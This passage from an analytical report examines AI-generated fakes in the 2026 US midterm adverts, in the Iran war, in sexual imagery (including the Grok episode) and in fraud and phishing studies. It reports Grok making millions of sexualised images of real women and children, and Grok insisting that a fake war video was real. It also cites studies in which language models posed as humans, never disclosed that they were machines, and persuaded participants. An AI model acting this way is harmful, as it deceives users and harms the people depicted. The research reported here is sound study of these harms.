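The May disclosure figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September count from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a higher total and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts.

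These sums are what sponsors paid to show the adverts and don't include the cost of making them. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 showing each of the 220 adverts found by October, so airtime would still take most of the money even if AI removed the entire cost of filming. The totals also include adverts that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so not all of the $187 million was spent on deception.

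The fall in disclosure may partly reflect how the project finds adverts. Its staff search for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for visuals that look generated. Adverts with disclaimers are the easiest to find, so they probably made up too large a share of the early counts. Still, most of the known adverts carried no disclaimer, although more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Many of those laws apply only to deepfakes, and there was no federal requirement.

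Some of the adverts were deepfakes by any definition. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) described a conservative group's advert in which Talarico seemed to wear a dress and sing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. The advert drew millions of views. Few viewers can have thought he really sang it, but Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such adverts may influence even people who recognise the AI. Experiments also suggest that deepfakes can influence people who don't believe them.

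Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported that the adverts' electoral impact was yet to be seen, and the later spending totals do not measure it. Paxton would presumably have attacked Talarico on religion and gender without AI, so the added effect of AI is the difference in impact between these adverts and ordinary attack adverts. In the Warren experiment, the equivalent difference was too small to detect.

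Fakes have also appeared in European campaigns. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, deepfakes of the opposition leader Péter Magyar circulated, as did an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. AI content was fairly scarce in the Dutch election of October 2025, but the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reported that some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content. Comparing the most successful fakes with typical posts makes fakes look more engaging than they are, because the most successful ordinary posts also draw many times the average engagement.

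### What spread during the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired back at Israel and several Gulf states. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh, who checks footage for BBC Verify, thought the war "might have already broken the record" for the number of viral AI images and videos in a conflict, according to the EBU's *AI on the frontlines*.

One AI video showed a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa in Dubai and causing an enormous explosion. A journalist at the Belgian broadcaster VRT noticed that the smoke looked cartoonish and concluded that an older AI generator had made the video. But the fake fitted what people already knew, because genuine videos showed smoke near the tower and Iran had hit Dubai's airport. Other AI videos showed missiles striking Tel Aviv and a skyscraper exploding in Bahrain. A forger also turned a satellite picture of an American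 naval base in Bahrain into one of a radar facility in Qatar.

Some fakes supported true claims. After air strikes killed at least 168 people at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. The image mainly made the attack more vivid, but it risked giving people an excuse to doubt that the attack had happened.

Estimates of the number of AI fakes in the Iran-Israel-US war vary enormously. *Disinformation and War Propaganda in the Iran-Israel-US War* (2026) cites a New York Times count of more than 110 distinct AI images and videos in the first two weeks. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items, with over 145 million views, from a pro-Iranian campaign in the first week. The newspaper counted distinct fakes, while Cyabra, which sells this kind of monitoring, used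 a broader category and probably included many copies. By Cyabra's figures, the items averaged only about 3,900 views each, and about 72% of the reach came from TikTok.

BBC Verify's examples of AI videos and fake satellite images had hundreds of millions of views in total, according to its reporter Thomas Copeland. AI footage can therefore reach people without a troll network having to build an audience first. But we can't tell from the view count how many people believed that Iran had flattened part of Tel Aviv, because a view can last a second, one person can account for many views, and plenty of viewers will have suspected a fake.

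Some prominent people were fooled, though not always by AI. The former French ambassador who shared a scene of missiles hitting Tel Aviv had fallen for an AI fake. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted a clip from the video game *War Thunder* as real combat, adding "Bye bye", and deleted it after other users corrected him. High-profile accounts also shared a clip of an earlier car accident as an attack on the American embassy in Riyadh. People who asked X's chatbot, Grok, about an AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv got insistent replies that it was real.

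Both governments and people seeking money spread these fakes. Tuquero (2026) reported that Iran released AI imagery through state-affiliated channels and used inauthentic accounts. Copeland's report described creators who earned money from the views their fakes attracted. X responded by threatening to suspend accounts from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they posted AI war footage without disclosing that it was AI-generated, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Creators paid by the view can profit from cheap AI generators even if their fakes change nobody's opinion.

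### AI footage against old footage

Jewish News reported in *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* that much of the misinformation was older footage. PolitiFact traced one supposed explosion in Iran to a 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, and another picture to a 2023 Hezbollah exercise.

People have also used old pictures, not made with AI, to support false written claims. The Iranian outlet Mehr reported that four missiles had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, which the American military denied (Euronews, 2026). A photograph and a video then circulated as proof, but both had been online before the war began, according to NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*.

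The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys fact-checking organisations across Europe every month. Its figures are the closest thing to a count of AI's share of disinformation, but they cover all subjects, not just elections and wars.

| Month | Fact-checks published | Concerning AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
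| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |

EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) called the June figure a record and linked it to that month's 12-day war between Israel and Iran. During the war, AI videos of the fighting became the most widely spread false content that EDMO's members reported. The share then doubled in nine months, according to EDMO (2026) and EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026).

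Of the fact-checks in March 2026, 665 concerned the Iran war. EDMO does not say how many of those involved AI, but it counted 338 AI fact-checks across all subjects. If all 338 had been about the war, they would have made up 51% of the war fact-checks. The true share was lower, because some dealt with other subjects, including the Hungarian election. So roughly half or more of the war fact-checks must have dealt with old footage, video games, false written claims or other deceptions that needed no AI.

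Fact-checkers don't check a random sample, though. Several organisations may write about the same famous AI clip, while none write about a false caption that few people saw. The figures also count articles, so a fake with ten million views counts the same as one with ten thousand. The overall rise is better evidence than any single month's share, since similar organisations made similar choices throughout. However, the share had already reached 20% in January 2026 and fell to about 17% in February.

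The most likely reason for the rise is that realistic video became easier and cheaper to make. By October 2025, OpenAI had released Sora 2, a free iPhone app. In tests reported in *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), it typically made a realistic ten-second video in under five minutes. The 2024 evidence comes from a time when such a video took more effort or money. The sceptics were right about that year, but their ratio of seven cheapfakes to one AI fake is probably out of date for wars.

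### Why the first hours favour fakes

When news of an explosion breaks, millions of people look for pictures, but only a few were close enough to film it. Some of them are sheltering or have lost internet access, and others aren't free to publish. In June 2025, Israel asked people not to share pictures of the places Iran had hit, and EDMO suggested that the resulting shortage of real pictures may have helped fakes spread. In March 2026, some well-known Germans in Dubai deleted their posts because they weren't sure what the Emirati authorities allowed.

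Journalists then have to check genuine footage. To locate the school in Minab, they compared satellite images with eyewitness videos and found two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings with signs in Farsi. A careful newsroom may publish nothing until it has done this, while an account that earns money from views loses income by waiting. For a few hours, then, people want more pictures than have been verified, and fakes meet some of that demand.

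Written rumours also spread in those hours, but a rumour about an explosion makes people want pictures of it. Old footage can meet that demand, and in earlier wars it usually did. A reverse-image search can find the earlier copy of reused material, which is how PolitiFact exposed the Hezbollah picture. But a generator can show the exact event in the news, such as a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa, and its clips have no earlier copy to find.

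The advantage fades as real pictures arrive, so such a fake does most harm if people act on it quickly. The crude image of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023 moved the stock market only briefly, but a trader who sold in those minutes lost money. A soldier or a frightened family could make a much worse decision in the same time. Election campaigns last for months, so candidates have time to answer most fakes. This may be one reason AI footage has been much more noticeable in wars, though a fake released on the eve of a vote would leave just as little time to respond.

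### Do AI fakes spread further than other falsehoods?

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analyzes 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a Community Note, a correction that users write and that X displays only if people with differing views rate it helpful. A language model used the notes to class about 5% of the posts as AI-generated.

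That 5% figure is unreliable. Three research assistants checked 400 of the posts. On average, they judged 75% of the supposed AI posts to be AI-generated, but also 22% of the supposedly ordinary ones. If their judgements held for the whole collection, about 25% of posts would be AI-generated. But they often disagreed with one another, and the true figure could be well below that. The classification errors also make any difference between the two groups harder to detect.

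Even so, the AI posts did somewhat better. After adjusting for followers, media type and several other features, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that they received 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more impressions than other misleading posts. AI therefore adds perhaps a tenth to a post's reach if the propagandist would otherwise have posted an old clip. If the propagandist would have posted nothing, nearly all of the fake's reach is additional. Cheap generators probably add more reach through these extra posts than by improving the ones people would have made anyway.

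The type of media mattered more than AI did. Misleading posts with an image received 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with a video received 54% more. This is one of the few comparisons of false text with false video on ordinary social media, and it supports the idea that video attracts more attention. Like the earlier comparison of Facebook posts, it can't isolate the effect of the medium. It also covers only posts that attracted a correction, and some of the posts without media linked to images or videos elsewhere.

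The AI posts were no more convincing overall, judging by a language model's believability ratings of 3,000 of the posts. The model rated 45% of the AI posts highly believable, compared with 42% of the others, but it also gave slightly more of them a low rating. Drolsbach and Pröllochs describe the AI posts as slightly less believable, but the ratings look more spread out, not lower overall. About 30% of the AI posts were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others, so some of the extra likes may have been for jokes.

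In March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording in which a cloned voice made Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appear to discuss killing civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 106 of the most-liked comments and found that 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust, though these comments may not represent everyone who heard the recording. Only about 10% of the reasons for distrust mentioned AI. Many commenters distrusted Gould or disputed the caption, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what the general had supposedly said.

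Their politics protected them more than their ability to spot a clone did, and might not have protected them against a fake that suited their side. According to Mohamed, most false material in Sudan's war was still text or footage taken out of context. One exception was a fake recording of the rival commander, Hemedti, plotting with civilian politicians. A member of the public had made it, and people knew it was AI-generated. Others later passed it off as genuine, and Sudan's national television broadcast it.

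## How much harm does fake sexual imagery do?

Unlike most false news reports, a sexual deepfake can do great damage without deceiving anyone. The harm also falls mainly on one identifiable person, whereas a political fake usually has a small effect on each of many people.

Text has no close equivalent to fake sexual imagery. Anyone can write a sexual story about a real woman, and a language model makes that quicker, but readers know the story is invented. A fake picture uses her own face, and people can react to it as a picture of her even when they know it is fake. A written rumour about her sex life can be just as cruel, but like other false claims, it does harm mostly when people believe it.

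### What victims describe

The most detailed research on victims covers image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes real photographs shared without consent. For *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2021), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 victims in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Many said the abuse had divided their lives into before and after. They also described the harm as ongoing, because someone could find or share the pictures again at any time. Some withdrew from friends and the internet.

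Much of this should apply to deepfakes, since a victim can fear that a picture will resurface whether or not it is real. A victim of a deepfake may be able to tell people that the body isn't hers, which could help a little. But never taking or sending an intimate photograph would not have protected her, because a deepfake can be made from an ordinary one.

The threat also affects people nobody has targeted. Britain's National Crime Agency and a child-protection charity have advised parents to limit the photographs they post of their children, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

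### How common it is

In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of fake sexual imagery and 1.8% said they had targeted someone else with it. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight said they knew someone it had happened to.

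The two surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so they don't prove that teenagers are at greater risk. Both miss victims who never found out, and probably some who didn't want to tell a researcher. Both surveys also predate the Grok episode.

Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, about twice the rate of 2025, when it received 397 in the whole year, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figure includes pictures altered with ordinary editing software, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service. Most victims presumably never report anything, so the reports are a better guide to the trend than to the total number of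 victims.

### The Grok episode

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often in replies that the person pictured could see. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January, in a post quoted in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

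Requests surged after X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Three groups examined samples of the material: Conger and colleagues at the New York Times, campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and AI Forensics, whose results Computer Weekly reported.

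| Analysis | Material examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of them apparently women |

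These figures do not show how many images were nude or how many people were victims. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would count. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether people had consented. Some of the images may therefore have harmed nobody, while one woman may have been the subject of hundreds. Conger and colleagues saw both celebrities and apparently ordinary users among the targets, but no one has published an estimate of how many people were targeted.

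The often-repeated figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children on one platform in 11 days is an estimate, which the Center scaled up from 101 such images in its sample. Chance alone means the true total could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, though even the lower figure is appalling. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats 23,000 as a minimum and describes all the images as child sexual abuse material, but the total could be lower, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

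### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, applies a stricter test by assessing each item against British criminal law. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

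The total rose only modestly, but there was a large shift to video. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reported that analysts found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The videos often showed real, recognisable children, and 65% of them fell into the most serious legal category. If the yearly figures are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

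*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the analysts identified 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the analysts recorded age and sex. This count excludes video, so it can't show whether the much steeper rise in videos has continued.

The IWF's numbers cover only what its analysts found, and one large collection can change a year's total. They also don't measure how many children are depicted. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing the same child.

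If the child in a fake sexual image doesn't exist, the harm is less direct. For example, police may spend time searching for an invented victim instead of helping a real one. Images of real children harm the child depicted, and if someone's abuse was photographed in the past, a new AI image can add to the pictures she has spent years trying to escape.

### What did AI add?

People were pasting faces onto naked bodies long before AI, so some of this abuse would have happened without it. But a convincing edit took skill and time, which limited most people to a few targets. Early deepfake programs took less skill but still needed many pictures of the target and hours of computing, while Grok's users needed only one photograph and a short written request.

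Suppose a competent editor would have needed half an hour for each of the 1.8 million images in the lower Grok estimate. The work would have taken 900,000 hours, or about 450 people working full time for a year. Nobody would have organised that, so almost none of those images would have been made without AI. Grok itself added fewer, because some of its users would otherwise have gone to a specialised "nudifier" website.

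Easier tools probably also changed who the victims are. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. That is about 11 videos per person, which suggests that its users focused on a fairly small group. When a fake takes seconds to make, anyone with a grudge or some spare time can target a classmate or colleague whom forum users would have ignored. The forum's total isn't directly comparable with Grok's, since an explicit video is usually much worse than a still image of someone in a bikini.

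The sceptics' two best arguments, that older methods were good enough and that distribution is the hard part, carry little weight for fake sexual imagery. A troll who uses a language model to write propaganda may only be replacing posts he would have written himself, but a teenager who makes a fake nude with an app would usually have made nothing without it, because older methods were too slow for most people. Distribution is easy too, since a bully needs only a group chat. The harm to the person in the picture is much the same however many people see similar pictures of others.

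### What the law has done

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a US federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

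Requiring platforms to remove images helps most when one picture is on one large platform. The victim has to find the picture first, and a whole school could see it in the 48 hours the platform has to remove it. The Act also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures.

In January 2024, Britain made it a crime to share non-consensual sexual deepfakes of adults. Creating them became a crime in February 2026. AI-made child abuse imagery was already illegal. Adapting or distributing AI models to produce such imagery is also illegal, and InternetUA reports that developing such a model can bring up to five years in prison.

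Enforcement against X has been slow. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case on 12 January 2026. On 14 October it was still gathering evidence and had made no finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover that.

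The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

The EU has since gone further by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers of other AI systems must have adequate safeguards against producing either kind of material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

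On the ban's first afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudifier websites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge the law, but the only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, which fits the worry that European regulators will struggle to reach operators outside Europe.

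The clearest evidence that anything reduced the harm comes from X's own restrictions. On 8 January, the company limited Grok's image creation on X to users who paid for certain features, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

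X made these changes under pressure from several governments, so regulators may deserve some of the credit even without a fine. But the restrictions did not initially apply to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised pictures after users said the subjects had not consented. The restrictions also did not apply to existing pictures. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

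### Did political fakes take the attention?

Critics argue that the early alarm about deepfakes of presidents drew attention away from the women whom deepfakes were already harming. The EU's timetable partly supports them. Its original AI Act of 2024 required labels on deepfakes, which helps people who might be deceived but does almost nothing for a woman in a fake nude. The ban on nudifiers came more than two years later.

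Critics are right that the early debate about deepfakes focused on elections, but it is hard to show that this delayed help for victims of sexual deepfakes, and American legislation is evidence against it. Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes but no federal rule requiring political adverts to disclose their use of AI. Alarm about elections may also have made politicians more interested in deepfakes of every kind.

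Text can also do sexual harm. In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim sends money or more images. British under-18s made more reports of it in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and 95% involved boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. The offender usually has to win the victim's trust through conversation, and a language model could hold many such conversations at once in fluent English. The rise in reports doesn't show how many offenders use language models.

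The threat still depends on an image. An image generator can supply one if the victim never sent any, so text and image generators are more dangerous together than either is alone. Harassment by text needs no image. Someone can have a model write a thousand different abusive messages to one woman, and they will hurt her without deceiving anyone. She can block the sender or have someone else read her messages, but she can't stop other people from looking at a picture of her.

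## Which kind of fake helps fraudsters more?

The frauds that take the most money rely mostly on text, because fraudsters usually have to talk with a victim for days or weeks before they can ask for a large sum. Fake voices and video matter mainly when the victim wants to check who they are dealing with, and one convincing call at that point can earn the fraudster millions. How much AI helps fraudsters in either case is uncertain, partly because most victims can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them.

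### What each medium does in a fraud

A large fraud usually has four stages, and the useful medium changes from one to the next.

| Stage | Text | Voice, images and video |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Emails, "wrong number" messages, dating profiles | Adverts with a fake celebrity, profile pictures |
| Building trust | Nearly all of the daily conversation | Photographs that support an invented life story |
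| Proving an identity | Messages from a hijacked account | Cloned voices, short face-swapped calls, faked selfies |
| Obtaining payment | Instructions, false account balances, invented fees | Sometimes an urgent call |

Some frauds skip stages, and others go through them quickly. A fraudster who sends a message about an undelivered parcel tries to get the victim's card number right after first contact, while a caller who imitates a grandchild in trouble goes through all four stages in a few minutes.

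Investment scams use every stage. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes adverts for free investment tips that lead people into WhatsApp groups. A "mentor" recommends shares, and other scammers pose as members and vouch for the advice. This is a small version of the false consensus that researchers fear from AI swarms, and one language model could write all the scammers' messages.

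The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, also describes fraudsters using both kinds of fake. Fraudulent investment clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives as endorsements. Scammers also use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. A fake celebrity can attract a victim, but the scammer needs the conversation to keep her involved until she pays.

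### Does AI write better phishing emails?

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into opening a link, giving up a password or sending money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, which used to take too long for most criminals to do in bulk.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a program that searched the web for each target, wrote a profile and sent a personalised email. They tested it on 101 people recruited around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran their test on 7,741 staff at a German university, as part of its security training.

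| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human edits | 56% | Not tested |
| Tailored by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The tie between AI and human experts in the smaller study is less impressive than it looks. The experts wrote a single email offering research positions, which went to their whole group of about 25 people, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. The groups were also so small that the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%.

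Czybik and colleagues made a fairer comparison. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, using the same kind of public information as the AI, and got more than twice as many clicks. But the team ran small, free models on their own hardware, and commercial models wrote better profiles in a brief trial. The staff also knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

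Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate of generic phishing, which is probably an overestimate. Only staff with information about themselves online could get a personalised email, while most of those who got a generic one had no such information. Among the roughly 300 people with online information who got each generic email, about 6.8% clicked on the AI-written one and about 4.9% on the human-written one. The click rate for AI-personalised emails was roughly 1.5 times the first figure and twice the second.

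More information about a target didn't make the emails work better. Staff with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrased more when it had more material, which made the emails less concrete. But the difference was small, with emails typically reusing 17% of the words in the longest profiles and 18% in the shortest. People with a large public presence may simply be warier of strangers. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants who rated 35 AI-written emails found the more personalised ones less suspicious, so personal details do seem to help when the reader can see them. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that a lower cost of writing does not make every message equally convincing.

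Price is the strongest argument that AI helps fraudsters here. In the two studies, AI-personalised emails cost three to four cents each. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write one by hand. Even at seven minutes each, the German researcher would have needed almost 390 hours to cover the 3,310 people the AI targeted. Few criminals would spend that long on ordinary staff. They would send everyone the same email instead, so AI's added effect should be measured against generic phishing.

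### A click is not a payment

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that better writing helps criminals steal much more money. A phishing email has to get past a filter, and after the victim clicks, the criminal needs a working password or a payment that the bank doesn't stop.

Filters are a weaker obstacle than the sceptic might hope. Heiding and colleagues first used ordinary scam emails from their own inboxes for comparison, but many email programs blocked them, often because other users had reported the same text or links. They had to tone the message down until it got through. AI can avoid that problem by wording each email differently. Czybik and colleagues set the university's filter to let their sender through, so their click rates don't account for emails it would have blocked. But when they tested the filter on the attacks, it flagged only one email in 3,949.

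The filter could still have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names, and criminals who send in bulk have to keep buying new web domains. But Heiding and colleagues estimate that the domains cost about a cent per email, which is too little to discourage anyone.

The later obstacles matter more. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password much less useful, and banks can hold or reverse suspicious transfers. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than for any other crime, but reported losses were only $216 million, about 1% of the total. Some phishing emails start larger frauds that the bureau probably counts elsewhere, so the loss figure understates their importance. It still suggests that most people who receive a phishing email lose little or nothing.

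Neither experiment can show how many clicks would have led to a theft, so Heiding and colleagues used a figure from legitimate online marketing. There, between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. They warn that the rate for crime may differ.

### Weeks of friendly conversation

Romance-baiting scams depend much more on text. The scammer befriends or courts the victim over weeks, mentions a profitable investment, and then steers her to a fake trading platform. The FBI says trafficked workers in Southeast Asia do much of this work under duress. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which includes many of these scams, cost Americans $7.2 billion in reported losses in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud.

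*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust, almost entirely through scripted text. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to pass the victim to senior staff, who took the money.

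All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their scam operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had it translate and polish their own messages. Most insiders also reported short face-swapped "verification" calls, so these operations already use fake text and fake video for different purposes. But none reported that AI ran a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage, and trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

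Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could take over the conversation by having 22 people chat with two strangers on WhatsApp for a week. One stranger was a trained member of university staff and the other an AI agent, but the participants thought both were human. The agent made typing errors, waited before replying and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app.

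The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), while the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also said they trusted the AI more, and one described it as "a very good listener". They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

This result is suggestive, but ten people against four is weak evidence. The two strangers recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may simply have wanted the second one more. The human partners had six hours of training, while a worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and be motivated by the threat of violence. Participants had to chat with each stranger for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether AI is good at getting a first reply. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier debates and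 fundraising chats in which AI outperformed skilled humans.

AI's added effect on these scams could still be small today. If a compound replaces a worker with a model and the victim loses the same amount, the victim is no worse off, and fewer people might be trafficked. AI adds losses when it helps compounds deceive more people or reach people they couldn't approach before. Translation probably already extends their reach, since insiders said workers used it to target speakers of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

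### When the victim wants proof

A victim who grows suspicious of a written message can ask for a call. Asking whether the sender is an AI is much less useful. Gressel and colleagues told three leading models to keep up a human persona and then questioned them repeatedly, and none of their replies revealed that they came from a machine.

The British engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 because a video call convinced an employee that a suspicious email was genuine. The employee, who worked in the Hong Kong office, received an email about a confidential transaction and suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). The employee dismissed the doubt after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that everyone else on the call was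 fake, including the chief financial officer, and that the scammers made the fakes from video and audio they found on YouTube.

Fortune (2024) reported that the employee then sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. No one discovered the fraud until the employee checked with the company. Arup said none of its internal systems had been compromised, according to MyJoyOnline, so the thieves seem not to have needed hacking.

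The Arup case is good evidence that fake video can convince people when text alone can't. The email had failed to convince this employee, so without the deepfake the gang probably wouldn't have got most of the $25.6 million. They might have found a more trusting employee elsewhere, but perhaps not one who could send that much.

Most criminals who impersonate executives or suppliers don't use video. In 2025, victims of business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying the wrong account, filed 24,768 complaints with the FBI and reported losses of $3 billion. Only 135 of those complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million. Scammers also don't need to clone a voice if they can write from a friend's real account. In the first half of 2026, the Singapore police recorded 391 cases in which scammers took over someone's WhatsApp account and messaged that person's contacts,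 often asking for an emergency loan.

Voice cloning matters most where a phone call is the normal way to ask for help. The FBI attributes just over $5 million of losses in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a frightened relative. That is about 0.6% of the losses it links to AI, a small share given that the specialists rated audio the most threatening medium for financial disinformation. Many victims may never report such a call, but the scam also worked before voice cloning, because a sobbing stranger on a bad line can pass for a grandson. The FBI has also warned about kidnapping hoaxes in which extortionists send a family altered "proof-of-life" photos or videos.

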